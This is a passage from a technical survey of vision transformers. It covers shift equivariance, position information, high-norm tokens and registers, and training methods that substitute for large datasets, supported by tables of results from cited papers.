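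For example, the row of pixels 5 1 0 2, which wraps around at the ends, can be divided into patches of two pixels as (5, 1), (0, 2) or as (1, 0), (2, 5). If the score is the sum of the squared patch totals, the first grouping scores 36 + 4 = 40 and the second scores 1 + 49 = 50, so the model chooses the second. Moving the row by one pixel gives 2 5 1 0. The possible groupings are the same, apart from their order, so the model again chooses (2, 5) and (1, 0).

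Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied this idea to four transformers that process images in windows or at several resolutions, and adapted their other layers similarly. On ImageNet, the adapted models gave the same label essentially 100% of the time under circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other, compared with 87% to 90% for the originals. Under shifts that bring new content into the frame, as happens when a real camera moves, consistency rose by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, from baselines between 92% and 94%. The adapted models also processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second.

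Choosing the grid this way helps somewhat with shifts by a fraction of a pixel, but it does not guarantee the same output. Michaeli and Soudry therefore remove high frequencies before each downsampling step and perform nonlinear steps at a higher resolution. They also use a form of attention that multiplies the queries and keys at each position and sums the products over the image. If the queries are 3, 1, 0 and the keys are 1, 2, 0, the sum is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. When the image shifts, both lists move together, to 0, 3, 1 and 0, 1, 2, so the sum is still 5. These sums determine how the model mixes the channels of the values, and the values move with the image.

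They compared three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. The consistency figures are for circular shifts.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Same label after whole-pixel shift | Same label after half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Grid chosen by content | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
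| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version was also the most robust to realistic shifts. Near-exact equivariance barely reduces accuracy, but training takes seven times as long. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of the slowdown to operations that current graphics processors run inefficiently. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) instead build in equivariance to rotations and reflections.

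### Shifts in widely used models

Large pretrained models remain sensitive to realistic shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compared slightly different crops of the same photograph, as if the camera had turned a little. It tested whether the predicted label stayed the same, and whether the most similar image, based on the model's features, stayed the same among 1,300 others of the same class. "Any shift" in the table means that the result had to hold for every possible one-pixel shift.

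| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, any shift | Same nearest image, random shift | Same nearest image, any shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary ViT | not reported | not reported | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

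The nearest-image test is strict, because a tiny change in the features can alter the result when two images are almost equally close. The predicted labels are much more stable, although even DINOv2, which was trained on a very large dataset, changes its label for 6.5% of images under the worst one-pixel shift. DINOv2 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-L have similar accuracy (84.1% and 83.5%) and similar consistency, in line with the study of 410 models. The ordinary ViT fits that study's pattern less well, because it is less consistent than ResNet50 at about the same accuracy. Michaeli and Soudry found that an ordinary ViT lost the most accuracy when crops moved by up to six pixels but did surprisingly well under sub-pixel shifts, so LEE may overstate how well ordinary ViTs handle shifts.

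Shifman and Weiss fixed most of the instability without retraining. They scored every possible crop of an image with a fixed formula and gave the model only the highest-scoring one, which usually stayed the same when the photograph was shifted. With DINOv2, the nearest image then stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for about 95% of photographs, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, often changed their answers to questions about an image when the image shifted by a few pixels. They also changed their answers when the question was reworded, so their instability does not come only from how they process images.

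### Position in the features of self-supervised models

A translation-equivariant feature map should look much the same everywhere on a uniform texture. *What DINO saw* tested this on microscope images of materials, which have no natural top, bottom or centre. It used a weighted sum of each patch's final features to predict the patch's coordinates, and scored the predictions with *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the centre. The score was 0.86 for a small DINOv2 and 0.97 for DINOv3, but only 0.07 for a ViT trained with ImageNet labels and 0.12 for CLIP. DINOv2 and DINOv3 therefore retain position even where it is unrelated to the content, while models trained to label or describe a whole image can discard it.

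DINOv3's high score is surprising because its rotary embeddings make attention depend only on the offsets between patches. But offsets can still indicate where a patch is, since a patch at the left edge, for example, has neighbours only on its right. In a separate test, a single attention layer with rotary embeddings learned to output every token's coordinates from random input.

The researchers then fine-tuned DINOv2 with a different scheme, ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to their distance. They measured distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so that no patch was at an edge. The *R*² on microscope images fell to −0.06, and the model outlined objects in ordinary photographs about as well as before. It also separated materials better in images of batteries, where the original features had led a classifier to assign regions partly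 by their position.

*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a related problem in training one model to imitate the features of others, including DINOv3 and SigLIP2. The new model also learns the older models' fixed noise patterns, some of which appear at the borders of the image or of attention windows. To prevent this, the developers shift the images during training so that the new model cannot determine exactly which position in an older model's feature map it has to match.

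## Where the learned structure differs from the structure of images

A model can fit its training images closely and still represent the world poorly. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle of the frame and hold the camera level. Position and angle therefore help to predict the label in a collection of photographs, even though a cat is still a cat in any position and at any angle. A model that learns such a dataset exactly will learn to depend on them.

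### A cat in the corner

Suppose that half the training photographs have the label "cat" and half have the label "sofa". If each photograph is divided into a 3 by 3 grid, the subject is always in the central square, but a fifth of the sofa photographs also show a cat in a corner. Later, a fixed security camera takes pictures in which a cat is equally likely to be in any of the nine squares. Two simple rules compare as follows:

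| | Say "cat" if a cat is anywhere | Say "cat" only if a cat is in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on photographs like the training set | 10% | 0% |
| Cats found in the security camera's pictures | 100% | 11% |

Training favours the second rule, and training on more photographs of the same kind would favour it more strongly. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions before classifying can barely express that rule, except by using the image borders. Its built-in assumption would lower its accuracy on the dataset but help it classify images from the security camera.

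Real datasets are less extreme, but collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily remove the problem. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, most of which people presumably framed around a subject. In short training runs, they compared four ways of selecting training images. They tested the resulting features with a linear classifier on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. Accuracy was always 13 to 16 points lower on ObjectNet. With the final selection, it was 72.8% on ObjectNet and 87.2% on ImageNet. Differences in backgrounds and classes probably account for part of this gap.

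A dataset can also require less spatial knowledge than the world does. BagNets are convolutional networks whose features each depend on a small square of the image, so they cannot relate distant parts. Their ImageNet accuracy is 41% with squares 9 pixels wide, 55% with 17 pixels and 61% with 33 pixels, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). This is consistent with *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), which calls a preference for texture over shape an "ecologically rational heuristic" for ImageNet. In that paper's test on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, ViTs classified images by shape more often than a ResNet did.

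### Shuffled patches

Shuffling the parts of a test image shows how much a trained classifier relies on their arrangement. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut ImageNet images into square patches and shuffled them at random. The models had trained on intact images, unlike those in the earlier experiments with a fixed pixel shuffle. DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did, and a version without position embeddings kept even more. In another test, with half the patches blacked out, a small DeiT still reached 70% accuracy, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. A larger DeiT reached 37% with only a tenth of the image visible.

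In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, on images divided into blocks and shuffled. Its accuracy was 84.1% on intact images and 57.8% when the shuffled blocks were 32 by 32 pixels. With 24 by 24 blocks, whose edges cut through the model's patches, accuracy fell to 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar convolutional network. The smaller blocks also contain less of the object, so misalignment with the patches may not explain the whole drop.

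Shuffling creates false edges between blocks. A convolutional filter slides across these edges, whereas a ViT's patches can fit entirely inside the blocks, so the convolutional network's lower score does not show that it has learned more about layout. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) lists other side effects, including broken objects and mismatched position embeddings, and treats a change in the prediction only as a sign of sensitivity to layout.

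Qin and colleagues then trained ViT-B/16 entirely on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1% on ImageNet, 5 points below the ordinary model. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other artistic images of the same classes, it scored up to 17 points lower, losing almost half of the ordinary model's accuracy. Spatial arrangement therefore adds little accuracy on photographs like those in the training set, but much more on unfamiliar kinds of image, where familiar textures may be missing.

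Qin and colleagues found that ViTs tolerated shuffling to a similar degree after pre-training on ImageNet-1k and on the larger ImageNet-21k. The task and the type of pre-training seem to matter more than the amount of data. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) trained networks on shuffled images to detect AI-generated pictures. CLIP still performed well, but the other models became less accurate or failed to learn the task.

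### Is the task too easy?

A ViT that tolerates shuffled patches may have learned a good deal about layout but need little of it to classify ImageNet images. Qin and colleagues found evidence for this by adding shuffled images to the training set and training ViTs to assign every class equal probability on them. Accuracy on shuffled images fell almost to chance, while a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k remained as accurate on intact ones (84.5% against 84.4%). A ViT without position embeddings could not have learned to treat the two differently, because its output does not depend on patch order. ViTs can therefore learn to use the arrangement of patches when the training task rewards it.

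Doshi and colleagues designed a task that cannot be solved without using the arrangement of an image's parts. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A model scores only if it identifies both animals, each from nine options, so guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

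| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets | 41% to 61% | 1% to 6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, Base size | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The supervised ViT and SigLIP have nearly the same architecture and ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use the arrangement of parts. Similarly, a ViT could solve the Gaussian task of Jelassi and colleagues without visible groups in its position embeddings. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, so reliance on local detail is not limited to transformers.

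SigLIP trained on far more images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from that of the amount of data. The pictures also all imitate paintings on a grey background, so a model trained only on ImageNet photographs may do badly partly because the style is unfamiliar.

A further experiment on DINOv2 is harder to explain by style. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. The score collapsed when patches in a middle layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they could attend only to patches further away. The supervised ViT depended less on distant patches.

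Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, found that supervised ViTs may have information about arrangement and then lose it. Each test used a model's features to pick out a photograph shown with two synthetic images that had similar local textures but a scrambled layout. In supervised ViTs, features from some early layers were almost perfect at this, but those from later layers were worse. In ViTs trained to fill in hidden patches, the score stayed high in all layers, though fine-tuning on ImageNet labels lowered the score.

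The convolutional network ConvNeXt also did poorly when trained with labels and much better when trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Keeping only the strongest 20% of the activations in the supervised version raised its score from 62.1% to 88.1%, so training with labels probably hadn't erased the layout information completely. However, the synthetic images were made in 10 steps of a process that normally takes 100, so a model might recognise them by leftover noise rather than layout.

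### New image sizes

The spatial structure a ViT learns is also tied to the image size it trained on. Using the model on larger images requires interpolating the learned position embeddings, which makes neighbouring embeddings more alike. If two neighbouring embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the embedding halfway between them has length 0.89 and a cosine similarity of 0.89 to each. The new neighbours are therefore much harder to tell apart than any the model encountered in training, and an attention head that learned to attend to the next patch may spread its attention over several.

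Attention would become less focused even with perfect embeddings. Suppose a head gives one neighbouring patch a score 5 higher than all the others, which multiplies its weight by *e*⁵, or about 148. Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{148}{148 + 195} = 43\% \;\text{ with 196 patches}, \qquad \frac{148}{148 + 1{,}023} = 13\% \;\text{ with 1,024 patches}.$$

Each patch also covers a smaller part of the object when the image is enlarged. Convolutional networks do not have the first two problems, but their filters must also process objects at unfamiliar sizes.

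DINOv3 uses rotary embeddings, which do not need interpolation when the image size changes. Siméoni and colleagues still trained it for another 10,000 steps on larger crops of several sizes, mostly 512 or 768 pixels wide instead of 256. Training at these sizes raised ImageNet accuracy only slightly, but it improved object tracking in video and high-resolution segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel. Afterward, the feature maps looked stable even on images more than 4,000 pixels wide.

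### Background tokens with information about the whole image

In some ViTs, a few patch tokens no longer describe their own patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on empty background. The token vectors at these spots were about ten times as long as the others and made up about 2% of the total. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as patches of plain sky.

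The researchers fitted linear models to these tokens and to normal ones, to find out what each kind contained:

| | Normal tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the patch's exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Identifying the aircraft model in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Identifying the car model in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

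A single background token can therefore be enough to identify a car elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses tokens from redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. This does little harm to classification, but the feature map loses local information at those patches, which is a problem for tasks that depend on what is at each location.

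In DINOv2, high-norm tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training. Scale is not the only cause, though, since DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had them at Base size. These experiments covered only transformers. Convolutional networks have less opportunity to use the same shortcut, because a small filter cannot move information from the whole image to one background position in a single step.

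The fix is to add a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discard them at the end. They give the model somewhere else to store global information, and the high-norm patch tokens disappear. One register was enough to remove them. The benefit varied a great deal between tasks and models. The table includes object discovery, in which an algorithm uses the features to locate objects without any labels:

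| Model | Object discovery, without registers | With registers | Segmentation, without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 46.6 | 47.9 |

In a trial run of the larger DINOv3, registers again removed the high-norm tokens, but the segmentation score fell from 53.2 to 53.0, so smoother feature maps do not always help. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes, as a percentage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and removed them by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining the model.

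*RADIO1D* (2026) found that SigLIP 2 puts the misplaced information in three patches, at the same positions in every image. Their features looked like errors but were much better than those of other patches at identifying the class of the whole image. These positions don't correspond to anything in the world. The pattern appeared even though SigLIP 2 trained on more than 40 billion image-caption pairs.

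### The loss of patch detail in DINOv3

DINOv3 lost spatial detail in a different way while its ImageNet accuracy was still improving. Siméoni and colleagues tested its features throughout a run of one million training steps. Segmentation accuracy fell after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level. At first, a patch's features were most similar to those of nearby, related patches. By 600,000 steps, they had also become similar to those of many unrelated patches.

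The problem arose as DINOv3's patch tokens gradually became more similar to the class token, which summarises the whole image. DINOv3 trains on two main tasks, one about whole images and one about hidden patches, and the image-level task increasingly dominated. High-norm tokens were not the cause, since the model had registers and the lengths of its patch tokens stayed stable.

Repeated images are unlikely to have caused the decline in patch features. With 4,096 images per step, the model had processed about 820 million by step 200,000, roughly half the number in its main dataset of 1.7 billion. Further training made the patch features worse, even though much of it was probably on new images. Siméoni and colleagues observed the decline in models larger than ViT-Large, but not in the smaller versions that learned from the finished large model. Some of these smaller versions were ConvNeXts,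 but their results do not show whether a convolutional network would deteriorate in the original training, because they did not go through it.

The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference. For each image, the Gram matrix lists the dot products between all pairs of patch features, after scaling them to length 1. Training then penalises differences between the current matrix and the earlier one:

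$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^T - X_G X_G^T \rVert^2 .$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the current patch features, and those of $X_G$ are the earlier ones. The features can keep changing without penalty as long as the similarities between patches, measured by dot products, stay the same. Suppose two patches had the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a dot product of 0. If they change to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the dot product is still 0 and there is no penalty. If both change to (0.71, 0.71), the dot product rises to about 1 and the penalty is large.

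Siméoni and colleagues added this penalty after the first million steps, and segmentation improved within 10,000 more. They obtained better results by giving the earlier model images at twice the resolution and then shrinking its feature maps:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Anchored to step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
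| Same, with double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Anchoring to the model from step 1,000,000 worked worse because its patch features had already deteriorated. Anchoring therefore requires a good checkpoint from early in training, and it preserves any mistakes in that checkpoint.

*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same method and also takes its anchor from a checkpoint at step 200,000. But anchoring may not restore every kind of spatial information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version anchored to a DINO model. In ViT-Base, anchoring made corresponding patches much easier to match between images. In ViT-Large, it preserved more of the patches' appearance in the deep layers but did not consistently improve matching. The penalty compares patches only within one view of a scene, so it doesn't directly require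 the same object to have the same features from another angle.

### Depth and matching points

Tests of depth and matching measure spatial knowledge more directly than classification does, because a correct answer depends on where things are. Siméoni and colleagues froze each model and used a linear layer to estimate depth from its patch features. For matching, they compared features directly to find the same point on an object in two views, or equivalent points on two objects of the same class, such as the left ears of two cats.

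| Model | Depth error | Same object matched | Same class matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (1.1 billion weights) | 0.372 | 60.1% | 56.1% |
| Web-DINO (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 55.0% | 32.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.494 | 49.4% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 (6.7 billion weights) | 0.309 | 64.4% | 58.7% |

Patch features in the best models contain a good deal of geometry, although the models were pre-trained without depth measurements or matching points. This supports the view that a model can tolerate shuffling because the task is easy. But scaling up does not always improve the geometry. Web-DINO is much larger than DINOv2 and does worse on all three measures. SigLIP 2 also does worse, although DINOv2 trained on fewer images (142 million). Within DINOv3, features from about layer 32 of 40 worked best for depth estimation and matching, while classification kept improving up to the last layer.

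Training with captions seems to weaken the link between a token and its place in the image. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored how well features matched the patches they came from. DINOv2 scored 0.927 and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions, scored 0.702, while CLIP, which is trained with captions, scored 0.201. Yet caption-trained models, including SigLIP 2, were among the best at the rearranged wolves and elephants. A model can evidently use the arrangement of parts to recognise an object without keeping precise local information in each patch token.

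## What can stand in for a larger dataset

In October 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that vision transformers need far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet-1k alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1% (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020). Training took about three days on one machine with eight GPUs. Because the network and the images were the same, the gain of about five points came from the training recipe.

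A better training recipe is one of several substitutes for a larger dataset. Some of these substitutes supply the spatial assumptions that the ViT's design leaves out.

### The DeiT recipe

Both recipes made 300 passes over ImageNet-1k, but Touvron and colleagues used much heavier data augmentation. They then changed one ingredient of their recipe, DeiT, at a time. These accuracies are for images of 224 by 224 pixels:

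| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8% |
| Without random rotations, colour changes and similar edits | 79.6% |
| Without repeated augmentation | 76.5% |
| Without blending pairs of images | 75.8% |
| With a different optimiser (SGD) | 74.5% |

Blending combines two training images into one and mixes their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% sofa. Another version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other. Repeated augmentation puts three altered copies of the same image into a training batch. The recipe also blanks out random rectangles and skips random layers during training, and removing either of these techniques dropped accuracy below 5%. Touvron and colleagues suspect that their other settings no longer suited the altered recipe. They did not retune those settings, so the table is only a rough guide to what each technique contributes.

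RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network of about the same size as DeiT-B, reached 82.9% with a similar training recipe, 1.1 points more than DeiT-B. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, RegNetY-16GF scored 98.0% and DeiT-B scored 97.5% without pre-training, though this took up to 7,200 passes over the data.

### How many images augmentation is worth

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, estimated how far augmentation and regularisation can replace extra data. They pre-trained ViTs of several sizes with 28 combinations of augmentation and regularisation, making 300 passes over ImageNet-1k and either 30 or 300 over ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k is about ten times larger, so 30 passes over it used about as much compute as 300 over ImageNet-1k. They conclude that well-chosen augmentation and regularisation help roughly as much as ten times more data.

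The table shows the best result for each model after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k with larger images:

| Model | ImageNet-1k, 300 passes | ImageNet-21k, 30 passes | ImageNet-21k, 300 passes | Original ViT, JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 80.7% | 80.2% | 83.7% | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.6% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 77.2% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

At equal compute, training on ImageNet-1k works as well as training on ImageNet-21k for the Small model, but is almost two points worse for the Base model and seven points worse for the Large model. The factor of ten is therefore too high for large models, which also gain the most from big datasets.

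Using augmentation and regularisation in place of more data also takes more compute. With only 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, they made all but the largest models worse. They helped more models at 300 passes, and the Base model then beat the original ViT pre-trained on JFT-300M by two points. It had processed about 4 billion images, counting repeats, twice as many as the original ViT.

Models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k also did clearly better on a set of 19 other tasks than models pre-trained on ImageNet-1k with the same compute, although their ImageNet scores were often close. On a dataset of about 3,000 pet photographs, training from scratch never came near the accuracy of a fine-tuned model, however long it ran. With 30,000 satellite images, it came close, but only after an extensive search and with a hundred times more compute.

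### What augmentation assumes

Part of what these ViTs learn about space comes from the augmentations people choose, as it does for Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks. A random crop keeps its label because a person decided that shifting a cat within the image doesn't change the label. Steiner and colleagues also flipped images left to right but not upside down, which suits photographs taken upright.

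Training on crops gives a model less thorough shift tolerance than building it into the architecture does. A 224-pixel crop fits into a 256-pixel image in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and 300 training passes cover at most 300 of them for each image. The training objective also requires only the same label for every crop, not features that shift with the image.

But a good training recipe does more than teach shift tolerance. Blending pairs of images, which made one of the largest differences in DeiT, mainly makes it harder for the model to memorise the training set. Touvron and colleagues used random crops in all their runs, so we can't tell from their results how much of DeiT's success came from spatial knowledge.

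### Learning from a convolutional teacher

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of a trained one (the teacher). Touvron and colleagues gave DeiT a second token like the class token. The class token learns to predict the true label *y*, and the new token learns to predict the teacher's choice *y*ₜ. In the simpler version with one set of predictions *Z*, the training loss is

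$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(Z, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(Z, y_t),$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The teacher labels each altered copy separately, which corrects some mistakes. If a crop has cut the cat out of a landscape, the true label is still "cat", but the teacher may choose something that is actually in the crop.

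The type of teacher mattered more than its accuracy:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| RegNetY-4GF (convolutional) | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| RegNetY-16GF (convolutional) | 82.9% | 83.1% |

The smaller convolutional network was less accurate than the transformer but still a better teacher. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the teacher's inductive bias. The student disagreed with a RegNetY-16GF teacher on 10.2% of test images, while a DeiT trained without a teacher disagreed with it on 13.3%. However, any student that copies a teacher should agree with it more often, whether or not it inherits the teacher's bias. A DeiT teacher may also be less useful because it makes the same mistakes as its student.

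Attention patterns provide better evidence. In *ConViT*, d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that DeiT's attention was more local when the model had learned from a convolutional teacher. The teacher gave only a class label for each image, so the student picked up some locality from those labels alone.

After 1,000 passes over the training data and fine-tuning on larger images, the distilled model reached 85.2% accuracy, one percentage point more than the original ViT-B/16 had reached with JFT-300M. The teacher had also trained on ImageNet-1k, so distillation added no images. It supplied a spatial prior through the teacher's predictions, because the teacher has locality and weight sharing built in.

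### Extra tasks about the layout of an image

Training without labels lets a model learn more from each image, and training it to fill in hidden patches particularly encourages local attention. Researchers can also add a small task about layout to ordinary training with labels. In *Efficient Training of Visual Transformers with Small Datasets* (2021), the model predicts how far apart patches are, using only their final tokens. This improved every transformer tested, in some cases by tens of points and at most by 45.

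Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, instead reward attention that forms a few connected blobs. In the last layer, they take the class token's scores for all patches, discard those below average and group the remaining patches into connected regions. If region *j* has a share *P*ⱼ of the remaining score, the spatial entropy is

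$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j .$$

The entropy *H* is 0 for a single region, 0.69 for two equal regions and 2.30 for ten. Training lowers *H* along with the classification error. This assumes that an object usually fills one or a few connected regions, which is true even of a bear half hidden by a tree, though not of a flock of birds. Peruzzo and colleagues report that the method matches or outperforms transformers with locality built into the architecture, and that it helps most on small and medium datasets.

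The spatial knowledge in these methods comes from the programmer, who has to supply the true patch grid, as for a convolution, but only during training. Shuffling the patches of every image in the same way makes no difference to an ordinary ViT, but it would ruin both extra tasks, because distances and connected regions would no longer correspond to anything in the picture.

### Starting close to a convolution

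A model can also start training with convolution-like attention and then move away from it. ConViT, the model of d'Ascoli and colleagues, does this in ten of its twelve layers. Each head begins with the positional scores from Cordonnier and colleagues' proof, which peak at one particular offset, such as one patch up and to the left. A learned gate *λ* then mixes attention based on position with attention based on content:

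$$A = \big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,\text{softmax}(\text{content}) + \sigma(\lambda)\,\text{softmax}(\text{position}), \qquad \sigma(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}} .$$

All gates start at *λ* = 1, so position determines 73% of the attention and content 27%. Adding the position and content scores inside one softmax works less well. If the first of two patches scores 10 higher on position and the second scores 2 higher on content, the first gets *e*⁸ (about 3,000) times as much attention, and the model is unlikely to learn much from content.

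d'Ascoli and colleagues trained ConViT-S and DeiT-S on fractions of ImageNet-1k, with more passes over the smaller fractions so that the total number of images processed stayed the same:

| Share of ImageNet-1k | DeiT-S | ConViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

The advantage shrinks from 13 points to 1.5 as the data grow. ConViT-S has about a fifth more weights, but a comparison at equal size gave a similar picture and also separated the causes:

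| Model | All of ImageNet-1k | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Positional attention with a random start and no gate | 81.6% | 54.6% |
| ConViT (convolutional start and learned gate) | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| Convolutional start, positional layers never trained | 78.6% | 54.3% |

More than half of the benefit came from using positional attention, even when it was randomly initialized. This attention takes the true offsets between patches as input, so the grid is built in before training begins. Initializing it as a convolution mattered mainly when data were scarce. In the last row, attention in the first ten layers was frozen as a set of random convolutions, yet the model still nearly matched DeiT on the full dataset and easily beat it on a tenth of the data.

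During training, ConViT's attention spread out in every layer where it had started local. The gates in layers 6 to 10 closed almost completely, so those layers stopped using position, while some heads in the first five layers continued to use it. DeiT-S's attention instead became more local in all layers during the first few passes through the data, then stayed local in the lower layers and spread out again in the upper ones. DeiT-S learned this local attention from ImageNet-1k alone, although Raghu and colleagues had found none in the lower layers of two much larger ViTs trained on the same dataset.

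Other methods leave the architecture unchanged. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) takes a few seconds to fit each head's query and key matrices so that the head initially copies the patch at one randomly chosen offset. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) explains that single offsets are the natural choice because softmax can't produce negative weights and tends to pick out one patch, and because different offsets can be combined into any small filter. *IBiT* (2025) uses learned masks to give attention the biases of a convolutional network, which made ViTs significantly more accurate on small datasets without a teacher.

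### Copying the pattern of trained weights

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, imitated trained transformers instead of convolutions. In pre-trained ViTs, they noticed that the product of the query and key matrices has a positive diagonal and that the product of the value and output matrices has a negative one. They therefore started training with

$$W_Q W_K^T \approx 0.7\,Z_1 + 0.7\,I, \qquad W_V W_{\text{out}} \approx 0.4\,Z_2 - 0.4\,I,$$

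where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are random noise and *I* is the identity matrix.

The formula contains nothing about images, but the position embeddings do. With the first product close to the identity, two patches attend to each other more if their position embeddings are similar, and Trockman and Kolter used fixed sine and cosine embeddings. For one such pair of numbers,

$$p_i \cdot p_j = \sin(\omega i)\sin(\omega j) + \cos(\omega i)\cos(\omega j) = \cos\big(\omega(i-j)\big).$$

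If *ω* is 30° per column, this is 0.87 for neighbouring patches, 0.5 for patches two columns apart and 0 for those three apart. Attention is therefore local from the start. The negative diagonal then subtracts some of this local average from the patch, which may act like a simple edge detector.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised a small ViT's accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%. With random position embeddings, it reached only 88.7%, which means that much of the gain depended on the grid. Copying the attention weights and position embeddings from a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet gave 91.2%. The method's two short formulas were therefore as good a starting point for CIFAR-10 as weights and embeddings learned from 1.3 million photographs.

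The gains from these substitutes overlap. On ImageNet-1k, mimetic initialisation raised a tiny ViT's accuracy from 67.8% to 71.9% with a simple training recipe, but only from 72.1% to 72.7% with the DeiT recipe. Its benefit also did not grow as Trockman and Kolter shrank CIFAR-10, although they had expected it to help most when data were scarcest. Perhaps it mostly makes the network easier to train. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) reports that another initialisation outperformed both the mimetic and default ones. With ImageNet-1k, it matched the accuracy that default initialisation achieved with ImageNet-21k.

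### Training on brackets before images

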